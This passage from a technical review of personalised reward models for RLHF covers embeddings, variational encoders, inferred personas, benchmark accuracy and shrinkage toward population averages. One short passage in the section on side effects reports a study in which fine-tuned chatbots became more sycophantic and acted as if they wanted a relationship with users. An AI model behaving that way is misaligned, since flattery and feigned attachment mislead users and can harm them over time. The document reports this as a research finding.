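e_u = e₀ + o_u

This embedding can serve as the weights of the model's final layer, in which case the score has the same form as with shared features. Alternatively, in a technique called soft prompting, the model takes the embedding as input before the prompt and the answer, as if it were an extra word. The embedding can then affect every later step of the calculation, so a taste for brevity could matter a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another.

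With an embedding for each rater, the model could simply memorise what each one chose. To counter this, Li and colleagues use every comparison twice in training, once with the rater's embedding and once with e₀ alone:

loss = α · loss(e_u) + (1 − α) · loss(e₀)

When α is 1, the common part gets no training of its own. Setting α to 0.5 gave better predictions in the paper's tests, even for the raters whose embeddings the model had learned.

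This design is weakest for new users, who all get e₀, and therefore the same scores, until developers have enough of their choices to train a personal part. The experiments used the ten most active raters in a dataset of summaries, who supplied about 2,300 comparisons each, and few chatbot users would ever make that many. Li and colleagues also tried a version in which each embedding is a mixture of five shared vectors, which resembles the prototype model but has no ideal points or distances.

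### Inferring a vector from a user's choices

Variational preference learning can add new users without fitting anything to them. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a second network, the encoder, to turn any person's comparisons into a vector z, which the reward model uses to score answers with r(x, y, z). A few comparisons leave a lot of doubt about someone's taste, so the encoder outputs a normal distribution over z instead of a single vector.

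In the version for text, a language model converts each prompt and answer into a numerical representation. The encoder combines the representations of the chosen and rejected answers in each past comparison, then merges the results across all comparisons to produce the mean and spread of the distribution. The system draws a z from this distribution, joins it to the representation of a new answer, and passes both through a small network that outputs the answer's score.

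Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together. If C_u is a set of comparisons by one rater, and the same rater preferred y₁ to y₂ in a further comparison, training tries to maximise

E_z[log σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))] − KL(q(z | C_u) ‖ p(z))

The first term averages the Bradley–Terry fit over vectors z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes moving q away from a fixed starting distribution p, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single number z with mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is 0 if q equals p, and 0.82 if q has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

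The penalty keeps the encoder from drawing detailed conclusions from a few choices. Raising the predicted probability of a rater's actual choice from 50% to 80% improves the first term by ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, which is too little to offset a penalty of 0.82. If the penalty is too strong, the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, and the model effectively pools raters' preferences again. Developers can reduce the penalty by multiplying it by a number below 1.

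The method needs only the usual comparisons and a record of which ones came from the same rater. Poddar and colleagues found that with larger datasets, repeating each training example four or eight times with different sets of the rater's past choices also helped, since new users could supply any of these sets. In their text experiments, they computed a user's vector from one to four choices on one dataset and two to eight on another.

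The system can also use the spread of the distribution to choose which questions to ask. A pair on which everyone agrees gives no information about a new user, so the system selects the pairs whose answers would reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this produced equally good behaviour with half as many questions.

### Why the scale of the scores needs care

Poddar and colleagues point out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. Adding the same amount to both scores is harmless, but differences in the size of the gap can cause problems. If a user always prefers one answer to another, a gap of 5 gives the preferred answer a 99.3% probability of being chosen and a gap of 50 gives it practically 100%, so the loss is close to zero either way. Two users who care equally about an answer can therefore end up with very different scores. When developers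 train one policy for both, the user with the larger scores can dominate the updates.

To prevent this, Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average predicted chance of beating other options in the data:

s(x, y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))

The new scores are Borda counts calculated from one person's predicted choices, and they always lie between 0 and 1. They keep the person's ranking the same, because raising r(x, y, z) raises every term in the average, but the gaps between scores now depend on the other options. If most of those options are terrible, two decent answers will both score close to 1, even if the user much prefers one of them. The rescaled scores make training more stable, but they don't measure how strongly each person cares.

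### Giving the model past choices directly

An encoder compresses a user's choices into a few numbers and may lose details. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can instead take the choices themselves as input along with each new answer it scores. This is called in-context learning. The system stores only the user's choices, and the model doesn't have to be retrained when the user makes another one.

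To analyse this approach, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a simplified transformer with one layer. Each past comparison has a feature difference d_i and a label c_i, which is +1 if the user picked the first answer and −1 otherwise. The layer averages the N comparisons and applies a matrix U, which it has learned from other people's data:

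m = (1/N) Σ c_i d_i

P(first answer preferred) = σ(m · U d)

Here d is the feature difference in the new comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that for some users these predictions stay wrong even with unlimited past choices.

A case with one feature shows why. Let every difference be 1 or −1, and let w be the weight the user gives the feature. With many choices, m approaches tanh(w/2), which is 0.46 for w = 1 and 0.91 for w = 3. To recover the true weights, the model would have to multiply m by 2.16 for the first user and by 3.31 for the second, but U is the same for both. If U is right for the first user, the model gives the second an 88% chance of picking the better answer, when the true figure is 95%. Only the strength of the preference is wrong here, but with several features the errors can differ between features and change the ranking.

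Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often someone picks an answer depends on how strongly they prefer it, so the logistic regression used with shared features would recover a user's weights from enough varied choices. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adapting to unseen users from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for more expressive transformers. Their proof shows only that decoding every user's average with the same matrix fails. In their simulations, a larger model, GPT-2, also did much worse on unfamiliar tastes, but its training data covered only a narrow range of tastes, which may be part of the reason.

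Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each choice took. In a standard psychological model, people decide faster when the difference in value is larger, and this difference equals half the average choice divided by the average time. For w = 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. For w = 3, they are 0.91 and 0.15. The formula therefore recovers both values of w. Because the method needs these averages, several people with the same tastes have to judge each pair. Sun and colleagues tested it on choices between foods and acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect in practice. With chatbot answers, people would spend much of the time reading, so a long answer could be mistaken for a difficult decision.

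A more basic problem is that ordinary language models can largely ignore which answer the user chose, as they did in the label-reversal test described earlier. But *Using Context Is Not Enough* also reports that adding the comparisons to the prompt greatly improved accuracy on the training data. The models evidently used the text of the comparisons, perhaps because the questions people ask are a clue to who they are. Such clues may not help with new questions.

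The paper's alternative is to write each comparison into a small part of the model's weights. In a chosen layer, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and let v be a vector associated with higher scores. Each comparison changes the layer's weight matrix W as follows:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

For a new answer with representation k, this adds η(k⁺·k − k⁻·k)v to the layer's output. The answer moves towards a higher score if it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one, and reversing the label reverses the change. The rule is similar to the update for personal feature weights but lacks the factor 1 − p, so a choice the model predicted counts as much as a surprising one. After these updates, the system can leave the past comparisons out of the prompt. Because every comparison adds a multiple of the same v, the system can store one vector per user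 for each adapted layer, the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻, instead of a whole matrix.

### Written profiles

A profile in ordinary language is the easiest record for a user to understand. The context-aware reward model of Pitis and colleagues takes such a profile as input along with the prompt and the answer, and is trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss as before. It is difficult to get the model to use the profile, because in most data the answer that is better in general is also better for the person described.

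Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under another context. In one pair of examples, which compares two essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is verified nutritional facts and the other is the effect on the food industry. Each criterion favours a different essay. If a model ignores the context and scores one essay higher by D, its loss on the two examples is −log σ(D) − log σ(−D). This is smallest when D is 0, so the model can do no better than give both essays the same score unless it uses the context. The researchers generated the examples with GPT-4 Turbo and deliberately made them clear-cut, so real user profiles will usually be harder to apply.

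Few users will write a careful profile, and some may not know what they prefer until they see it. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model infer one from past choices:

1. The language model sees a prompt and two answers, suggests which answer the user preferred and why, and makes a prediction. The system keeps the explanation only if the prediction is correct. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's choices and selects the set of explanations that best predicts other choices it has held back.
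2. The language model summarises the selected explanations in a short description of the user, called a persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system again tries ten sets of past choices and keeps the most useful examples.

The reward model then receives the persona and the examples with each new pair of answers. Because both are plain text, developers can move them from one language model to another, including models available only through a company's API. Adding a user takes many calls to a language model but no training.

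The procedure includes these checks because a choice doesn't reveal its reason. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers about tax may like brevity, or may have noticed that the longer one was wrong. Ryan and colleagues expect only 5 to 15 comparisons per user, so few are left for checking. If three choices are held back and ten sets of explanations predict no better than coin flips, there is still a 74% chance that at least one set gets all three right. A persona can therefore be plausible, pass its test and still be false. The user can at least read a persona and object to it, which is hardly possible with a vector.

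### What each design stores and what a user can inspect

Work from 2026 tries to make the numerical designs more readable. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study reward models made up of several scoring functions, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts:

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

The router's weights π_k add up to 1 and depend on the prompt, and the formula has no term for the user. To personalise the model, developers keep the experts fixed and adjust the router until the combined scores fit a set of choices.

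With conventional training, the experts turn out almost identical, so the router has little basis for choosing among them and gives each about the same weight. Wang and colleagues add three penalties to the loss. The first applies when the router spreads its weight over many experts for a single prompt. The second applies when it favours the same experts for all prompts, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the first. The third applies when different experts make similar judgments.

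With specialised experts, the router gave one expert 88% of the weight for an online forum question about crushing garlic before cooking. That expert's other prompts were also mostly about cooking. Of the prompts for which each expert received the most weight, 85% came from its main category, compared with 61% under conventional training. Specialised experts also gave the router a wider choice. Adjusting to 50 comparisons improved predictions about 2.7 times as much as it did with conventional experts, although accuracy on general preferences was slightly lower. Each set of 50 comparisons represented a single criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, rather than a real person's mixture of tastes.

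The experts are only partly interpretable. A language model described one of them as active when a prompt "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", which tells us when the expert is used but not what it rewards. A user who saw that the expert for personal advice had gained weight would not know whether to expect more sympathy or more bluntness. The correlation between the descriptions and the router's actual weights also averaged only 0.38.

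The table compares the designs:

| Design | Stored for each user | What a new user supplies | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | One weight per feature | A few choices, followed by a regression | Weights, if someone can interpret the features |
| Prototypes | K weights | 10 to 20 choices in tests | Similarity to each prototype, if someone can describe the prototypes |
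| Trained embedding | One vector | Enough choices for further training, otherwise generic scores | Very little |
| Inferred vector | Mean and spread of z | 1 to 8 choices in tests | Very little |
| Choices in the prompt | The comparisons | Any number of choices | The choices, but not what the model infers from them |
| Choices written into weights | One vector per adapted layer | Any number of choices | Very little |
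| Written profile | Text, sometimes with examples | A profile, or about 5 to 32 choices to infer one | The whole text |
| Sparse experts | An adjusted router | 50 choices in the main test | Descriptions of the prompts each expert handles |

The methods can't be ranked by their numbers of choices, because the tests differ in difficulty. Several tests used simulated users of only two types, and one well-chosen comparison can be enough to tell two types apart. Ryan and colleagues worked with real people, whose tastes vary in many more ways.

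A readable record doesn't necessarily explain the scores, because a sentence in a profile can have no effect on them, just as the labels on past choices can. A developer could check this by changing the sentence and seeing whether the scores change. Readable records also carry a privacy risk, which Wang and colleagues mention for their experts. The risk is more obvious for a written description of someone's habits and opinions.

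### From a conditioned score to an answer

A common goal in RLHF is a policy that favours high-scoring answers but stays fairly close to the original language model. With a conditioned reward model, the ideal policy for user u is

π(y | x, u) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y, u)/β)

Here π₀ is the original model, and β sets how closely the policy stays to it. The scale of the scores also matters here. If π₀ gives two answers equal probability and β is 1, a user whose scores for them differ by 1 gets the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, while a user whose scores differ by 10 gets it almost every time. If the larger gap is only an accident of training, the second user's answers are more strongly personalised for no good reason.

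The easiest way to use the scores is to generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score, as Barreto and colleagues suggest for their model. This works with any of the designs above, and a corrected profile takes effect immediately. But it can only select from what the policy writes. If the kind of answer a user wants makes up 5% of the policy's output, 16 attempts will include at least one such answer 56% of the time, and the system has to generate all 16.

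Guided decoding, which Chen and colleagues list among the uses of their model, applies the score while the policy is still generating an answer. Suppose the policy would start with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Although" 40% of the time, and that for this user, answers starting with "Yes" would score 1 on average and those starting with "Although" would score 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives about 36% for "Yes" and 64% for "Although". The system repeats this for every word or part of a word, so it has to estimate the final score of an unfinished answer, which a reward model trained only on complete answers may estimate badly.

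Developers can also train a policy that takes the user's record as an input. Poddar and colleagues draw many different vectors z from the starting distribution during training and reward the policy according to each one, so it practises on a range of tastes before any new user arrives. Li and colleagues skip the separate reward model and adapt direct preference optimization. They replace the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with

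β log(π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x))

which is higher the more the policy favours an answer for this user compared with the original model. Either way, the policy has to write only one answer per request, but it costs more to train, and it can learn to ignore the user's record just as a reward model can.

Wang and colleagues instead trained a separate policy against each adjusted reward model, one for creativity and one for scientific rigour. That may be practical for a few criteria that many people share, but training a separate policy for every user would take far more computing resources than storing a vector or a page of text for each.

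## How much conditioning improves predictions and answers

Most tests of a conditioned reward model measure accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a user chose. Guessing gets 50%, and no model can get 100% because people contradict themselves. Far fewer researchers have studied whether users like the answers a personalised system produces.

### Preferences that depend entirely on context

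Pitis and colleagues ran an early controlled test on their dataset of preferences that reverse under another context. Their model scored 51% without the context, and 98.5% with a one-sentence criterion in its input and fine-tuning on similar examples. The reward model they started from already reached 86.7% with the criterion alone, so much of the gain didn't need fine-tuning. In a small check, people agreed with 97 of 100 GPT-4 Turbo labels.

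For a second test, the researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label 1,000 pairs of examples as each of these users would. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile from 2, 8 or 32 of a user's choices, and the fine-tuned reward model predicted the labels with that profile in its input:

| Simulated user | No profile | Inferred from 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
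| 1 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

With 32 choices, the average gain is 23 points, but user 3 gains 45 and user 5 less than 8. Users 3 and 4 have the most to gain because the model's default judgments go against their tastes, so they start well below 50%. The labels are also unreliable, since GPT-4 Turbo matched its own earlier labels only 74% of the time when it had the true profiles and scored each answer separately.

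Some models ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told several models to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model still preferred the normally better answer 87% of the time, compared with 29% for the fine-tuned model.

The gain shrank to less than one percentage point on real people's choices. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots, and had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the answers. Adding this context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer the visitor had picked, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the choice.

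### Predicting the choices of real people

Testing personalisation on real people requires several choices from each person, and few public datasets include them. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only public dataset that combines lasting user identifiers, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several answers to the same prompt. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models to prompts they had written themselves.

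Ryan and colleagues built the benchmark PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. It includes 131 Arena users, with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. The table gives accuracy on test users for reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. It includes one method not described earlier, group preference optimization, which trains a small transformer to predict choices from numerical representations of a few past choices.

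| Reward model | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to judge | None | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe | Inferred persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Group preference optimization | Past choices | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | Past choices | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Prototypes (PAL) | Past choices | 56.7% | 54.2% |
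| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | None | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe | Inferred persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The pooled model beats every conditioned model except its own version with personas added, and the difference between those two could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals extend more than 5 points either way on Chatbot Arena and about 1.7 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues tried three sizes of Llama, with and without examples alongside the persona, and found that adding SynthesizeMe to the pooled model changed its accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points.

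The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conditioned models. The pooled model could learn from everybody's comparisons, about 43,500 in PRISM, while the three older conditioned methods could learn only from people with enough past choices. The persona version also had limited training with personas, since only 18% of the Arena training examples included one. The benchmark is also deliberately hard, because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language models disagreed strongly about the better answer, which pushes any unaided language model's accuracy towards 50%.

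More data per user helps the language model that acts as a judge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison between 2 and 15. If the trend continued, a few dozen comparisons would make a large difference, but the data don't go beyond 15. Past choices were also more useful than demographic facts. On PRISM, the same Llama correctly predicted 57.8% of choices when its prompt included examples of the user's past choices and 53.9% when it included the user's demographic details.

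Much of what the inferred personas contain would apparently suit almost anybody. Before their conversations, PRISM participants wrote down what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether each persona strongly matched a participant's statement. Personas from the largest Llama matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user's about 47% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small.

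Reported improvements from newer methods are modest. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that writes a persona and a list of weighted criteria for each request before it scores the answers. The model beat earlier methods by an average of 2.31% on benchmarks for personalised reward models. Generating several such lists and adding scores based on the preferences of similar users gained about 3% more. The confidence intervals in PersonalRewardBench suggest that confirming improvements of this size requires many test users.

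Reward models fitted to one person at a time do poorly with little data. *EXACT* (2026) tested such models on ten people who had each compared between 20 and 100 pairs of summaries. The models correctly predicted about 54% of choices with two of the three base language models and 61% with the third.

### How much a better general model would give

PersonalRewardBench allows a rough split of the gain. With Llama 3.1 8B on Chatbot Arena, training on everybody's choices raised accuracy by 14.6 points over the untrained judge, and adding personas and examples raised it by another 1.4. On PRISM, pooled training added 11.5 points and the personas took away 1.6. A stronger language model can have a similar effect without any training on these choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 68.1% on Chatbot Arena with no information about the user, and SynthesizeMe lowered this to 66.4%. (Ryan and colleagues suspect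 that Google had used the public Arena data to train it.)

General quality can explain high scores even on a benchmark meant to exclude it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation.

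But in the main test, the models received no information about the user. If the two answers differed only in personal fit, accuracy should have been close to 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to an overlap between personal criteria and what people like in general. Their human raters also scored the intended answers higher for helpfulness, with averages of 4.89 to 4.97 on a five-point scale, depending on the subject area, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others. So a model can score well on this benchmark without knowing what the individual wants.

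The researchers also tested the models with information about the user. Adding the user's past questions directly to the input lowered accuracy. When a separately trained model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without a profile. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the models were given the true criteria. The models could apply a stated preference, as in the pineapple example, but had trouble inferring one from the user's history.

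### What the LaMP figures measure

Gârbacea, arguing for personalisation, claims much larger gains, with personalised models doing 15–30% better on a benchmark called LaMP. Gârbacea attributes this figure to the 2024 paper that introduced LaMP, but doesn't explain which tasks or baselines produce the range.

LaMP's tasks, as *PROPER* (2025) describes them, include predicting which of two papers a researcher will cite, which tag someone will give a film and how someone will rate a product. Others ask for a news headline, a paper title or a tweet in a particular person's style. LaMP doesn't measure preferences between answers. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses the usual measures, which are accuracy for citations and tags, error size for ratings, and ROUGE for texts. ROUGE counts how many words and word sequences a generated text shares with the one the person wrote.

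A system can therefore improve its LaMP score by imitating people more closely without giving them answers they like better. A scholar who writes long titles may still want a chatbot to answer in one plain sentence. The 15–30% figure may be an accurate measure of imitation, but it doesn't measure how much conditioning would improve a reward model.

### Gains depend on disagreement

Part of the reason for such different results is that conditioning can help only where people's preferences differ. Suppose that p_u is the chance that user u picks the first of two answers. Barreto and colleagues compare the best that a system can do with and without knowing the user:

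pooled: max(average of p_u, 1 − average of p_u)

conditioned: average of max(p_u, 1 − p_u)

Suppose people choosing between two answers pick their own favourite 80% of the time. If 90% of people share the same favourite, a pooled model can predict 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of choices correctly. Conditioning on the user can raise that to at most 80%, a gain of 6 points. If only 60% of people share a favourite, the pooled model's accuracy falls to 56%, and perfect conditioning would add 24 points.

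Barreto and colleagues tested adaptation to individual users with simulated people, who gave different weights to an answer's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and adherence to instructions. Their reward model learned shared features from 120 raters, then adapted to three new users with 10 to 90 comparisons from each. When most raters cared mainly about one quality, the pooled model did about as well as the adapted one for two of the new users, because their tastes were close to the average. Only the third, who valued two qualities and disliked another, clearly gained from adaptation.

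The researchers then replaced the raters with a population that included groups with opposite tastes. The three new users were the same as before, but the pooled model's accuracy fell to chance, while the conditioned model's stayed about the same. The benefit of conditioning for a given user therefore depended on who else had supplied training data.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found a similar pattern when they compared eight methods on three datasets:

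| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often the majority's choice matched each user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped more on the two simulated datasets, with the largest gains on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, where five active raters had compared summaries of Reddit posts, nearly all methods performed about the same as the pooled model. The exception, a method that put three of the user's past comparisons into a language model's prompt, did little better than guessing on any dataset. The trained embeddings of Li and colleagues gave the best accuracy on all three datasets, up to 6% better than a separate reward model for each user.

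Where users disagreed strongly, the methods differed by up to 36%. This is the gap between good and bad methods, not the benefit of personalisation. Writing the user's identifier in the prompt, for instance, failed to capture the opposing tastes in P-SOUPS, and more training data didn't help.

### What averages hide

Average accuracy across users can be high even when predictions for a minority are poor. In Personal-LLM, where eight existing reward models simulate the users, the majority's choice agrees with one of them only 33% of the time. If a conditioned model raised accuracy for this user from 33% to 90% and changed nothing for the others, the average over all eight would rise by only about 7 percentage points.

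In the test by Dong and colleagues, the pooled model failed the most unusual user. A separate reward model learned that user's preferences well, while the trained embeddings learned them only partly, despite having the best average. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the embeddings, which served this user less well than the separate model.

Barreto and colleagues also used eight existing reward models as simulated users, holding out each one in turn as the new user. With enough comparisons, their conditioned model clearly beat the pooled one for some of these users and matched it for the rest. But they had kept only the examples on which at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority, which left 401 of the 985 test examples. The gains would have been smaller on the full set.

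Results for new users differ sharply between simulated and real people. On Personal-LLM, which simulates its users, group preference optimization needed 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to come close to separate models trained on 100,000. The same method predicted about 56% of the choices of real users in PRISM, who supplied far fewer comparisons. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, so 30 of their choices probably reveal more about their preferences than 30 choices by a real person.

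### Whether people prefer the answers

Better predictions don't guarantee better answers. A reward model may be accurate on test pairs but still choose badly among the answers a policy generates, especially if those answers are similar.

The most direct evidence comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the PRISM study, they brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

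- The first was an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.
- The second was the same model after direct preference optimization on all PRISM participants' choices, without information about who had made them.
- The third was trained on the same choices but also had a learned embedding for each participant, following the method of Li and colleagues.
- The fourth had no further training but received a description of the participant in its prompt, based on either demographic details or a fuller summary by GPT-4o. For about half of the participants, it was a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

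Participants ranked the chatbots, rated the conversations from 0 to 100 and stated how much they would pay for each. They preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary one and to the one with a description in its prompt, even though the latter processed 38 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) when answering. But the model with personal embeddings was only slightly better than the one trained on pooled choices, so nearly all of the benefit came from training on a diverse group's preferences rather than from knowing who held which preferences.

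Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model did so well partly because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things. The prompt would then already contain some information about the user, and the model could learn what people who ask that kind of question usually like.

The result may understate what conditioning could achieve. Participants had supplied only about 46 ratings on average, and their tastes may have changed in the two years since. The original answers also came from 2023 models instructed to write fewer than 50 words. Someone with hundreds of recent conversations would give a system much more to learn from. Still, the comparison between the pooled and personalised versions was fair, because both learned from the same people's choices and those same people judged the results.

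Barreto and colleagues tested a conditioned reward model that selects among a policy's answers, which neither this experiment nor the memory study described earlier did. Their users were simulated, with preferences defined by formulas that favored, for example, long answers or many adjectives, and no person read the answers. For one of these users, a model adapted with 30 comparisons chose a better answer from 40 candidates than the pooled model did 66% of the time, excluding ties.

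Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark also lead to better answers. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small policy, and then to train the policy. A larger language model, given the user's criteria, graded the results. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark ranking and their ranking by these grades was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. Both correlations were higher than PersonalRewardBench's. But with only six models, two random rankings would have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that accuracy on this benchmark leads to better personalised answers.

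Simulated users can't easily replace real ones. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's PRISM profile. The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots roughly the same overall as the real ones did. But they predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own consistency would allow, talked about different topics and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. Simulation may be good enough to show which method is better on average, but it is a poor way to tell whether a particular person's answers have improved.

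### Side effects on safety and quality

Fitting a reward model to one user can make it worse at other things. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a reward model trained for safety and reasoning on individual users' preferences, then tested them on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. After training on the two simulated datasets, the copies predicted the users' choices better, but their accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. After training on TL;DR, where users mostly agreed, that accuracy hardly changed.

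The researchers call this loss a "personalization tax", but personalisation may not cause all of it. They compared each copy with the model before fine-tuning, and further training on any narrow dataset can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier. Comparing each copy with one fine-tuned on the pooled preferences from the same dataset would show how much of the loss comes from personalising. It is also unclear whether models that share most of their parameters across users would lose as much as these separate copies.

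In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning made the chatbots wordier, more sycophantic, and more inclined to act as if they wanted a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward these traits in short-term evaluations and warn that the traits could be harmful in the long run. Training on pooled preferences was enough to produce them, so removing the personal embeddings would not solve the problem. A system that keeps learning from one person's approval could make the problem worse, but an experiment with a few conversations per participant is too short to test that.

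## Where pooling remains inside a conditioned model

A conditioned model that has seen only a few of a user's choices has to guess the rest of that person's preferences from other people's. Statisticians call the standard way of doing this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate for each individual towards the population average:

estimate = w × (what the user's own choices suggest) + (1 − w) × (population average)

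A common formula for the weight is w = n/(n + c), where n is the number of comparisons the user has made and c is a constant. If c is 20, five comparisons give a weight of 5/25, so 20% of the estimate comes from the user and 80% from everybody else. The user's share reaches 50% after 20 comparisons and 90% after 180. A new user has a weight of 0, so their estimate is just the population average.

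Suppose +1 stands for a preference for direct answers, −1 for an equally strong preference for careful ones, and the population average is +0.5. If a user's choices suggest −1, the estimate after five comparisons is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2, so the system still gives this user direct answers. The estimate turns negative only after more than ten comparisons. A user whose preference is +1 gets direct answers from the start.

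### Why other people's choices help

If tastes and noise both follow bell curves, the best value of c is the noise variance of a single comparison divided by the variance in taste between people. A value of 20 therefore suits comparisons that are very noisy relative to how much people differ. If the variance between people is 1 and the noise variance is 20, the average squared errors are:

| Comparisons from the user | Population average only | User's own choices only | Mixture |
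|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No estimate | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

When a person has made five comparisons, the population average predicts their taste much better than their own choices do, and a mixture of the two predicts it better than either alone.

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) measured how much other people's choices help predict a new user's, though for products and travel rather than chatbot answers. In a survey of American car buyers who chose among three vehicles, a model fitted to other buyers predicted 64% of a new user's choices before seeing any of them. A model that started with no information about anyone's tastes predicted 34%, which is about chance. In a Swiss travel survey, the same kind of uninformed model did worse than chance because, despite having no information about tastes, it favoured options with extreme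 prices or travel times.

When no earlier users exist, Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model to estimate a person's trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and use those estimates as a starting point. On all seven of their datasets, this was more accurate than starting from nothing. But on four of the seven, the language model did no better when it was also given the user's age, income or other details. There, the new user's starting point was mostly the language model's estimate for a typical person.

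Correlations between other people's preferences also affect the estimate. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns these correlations from other people's complete profiles, asks a new user a few questions and fills in the remaining preferences. If most people who want short answers also dislike caveats, someone who asks for short answers will get fewer caveats. This will usually be right, but a user who wants short answers with caveats has to correct it.

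Developers can also set the strength of the population's influence by hand. In *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, a new user starts from a mixture of several groups' averages. A fixed constant sets this starting point's influence, regardless of how many observations it summarises.

### Pooling that fades and pooling that stays

The population average loses influence as a user makes more choices, but other kinds of pooling remain however much data is collected. If the user context is a country, an age band or a cluster of similar users, everyone in the group gets the same scores.

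A fixed set of shared features has a similar effect. If two answers have identical features, the model gives them equal scores for any given user, whatever that user's personal weights. Training also fits the features to all raters' choices together. Suppose there is room for one more feature, and one taste affects the choices of 40% of raters while another affects 2%. Other things being equal, representing the common taste reduces the total loss more, so the feature is used for that taste. The model could then be unable to represent the rare taste, even for a user who supplies thousands of comparisons.

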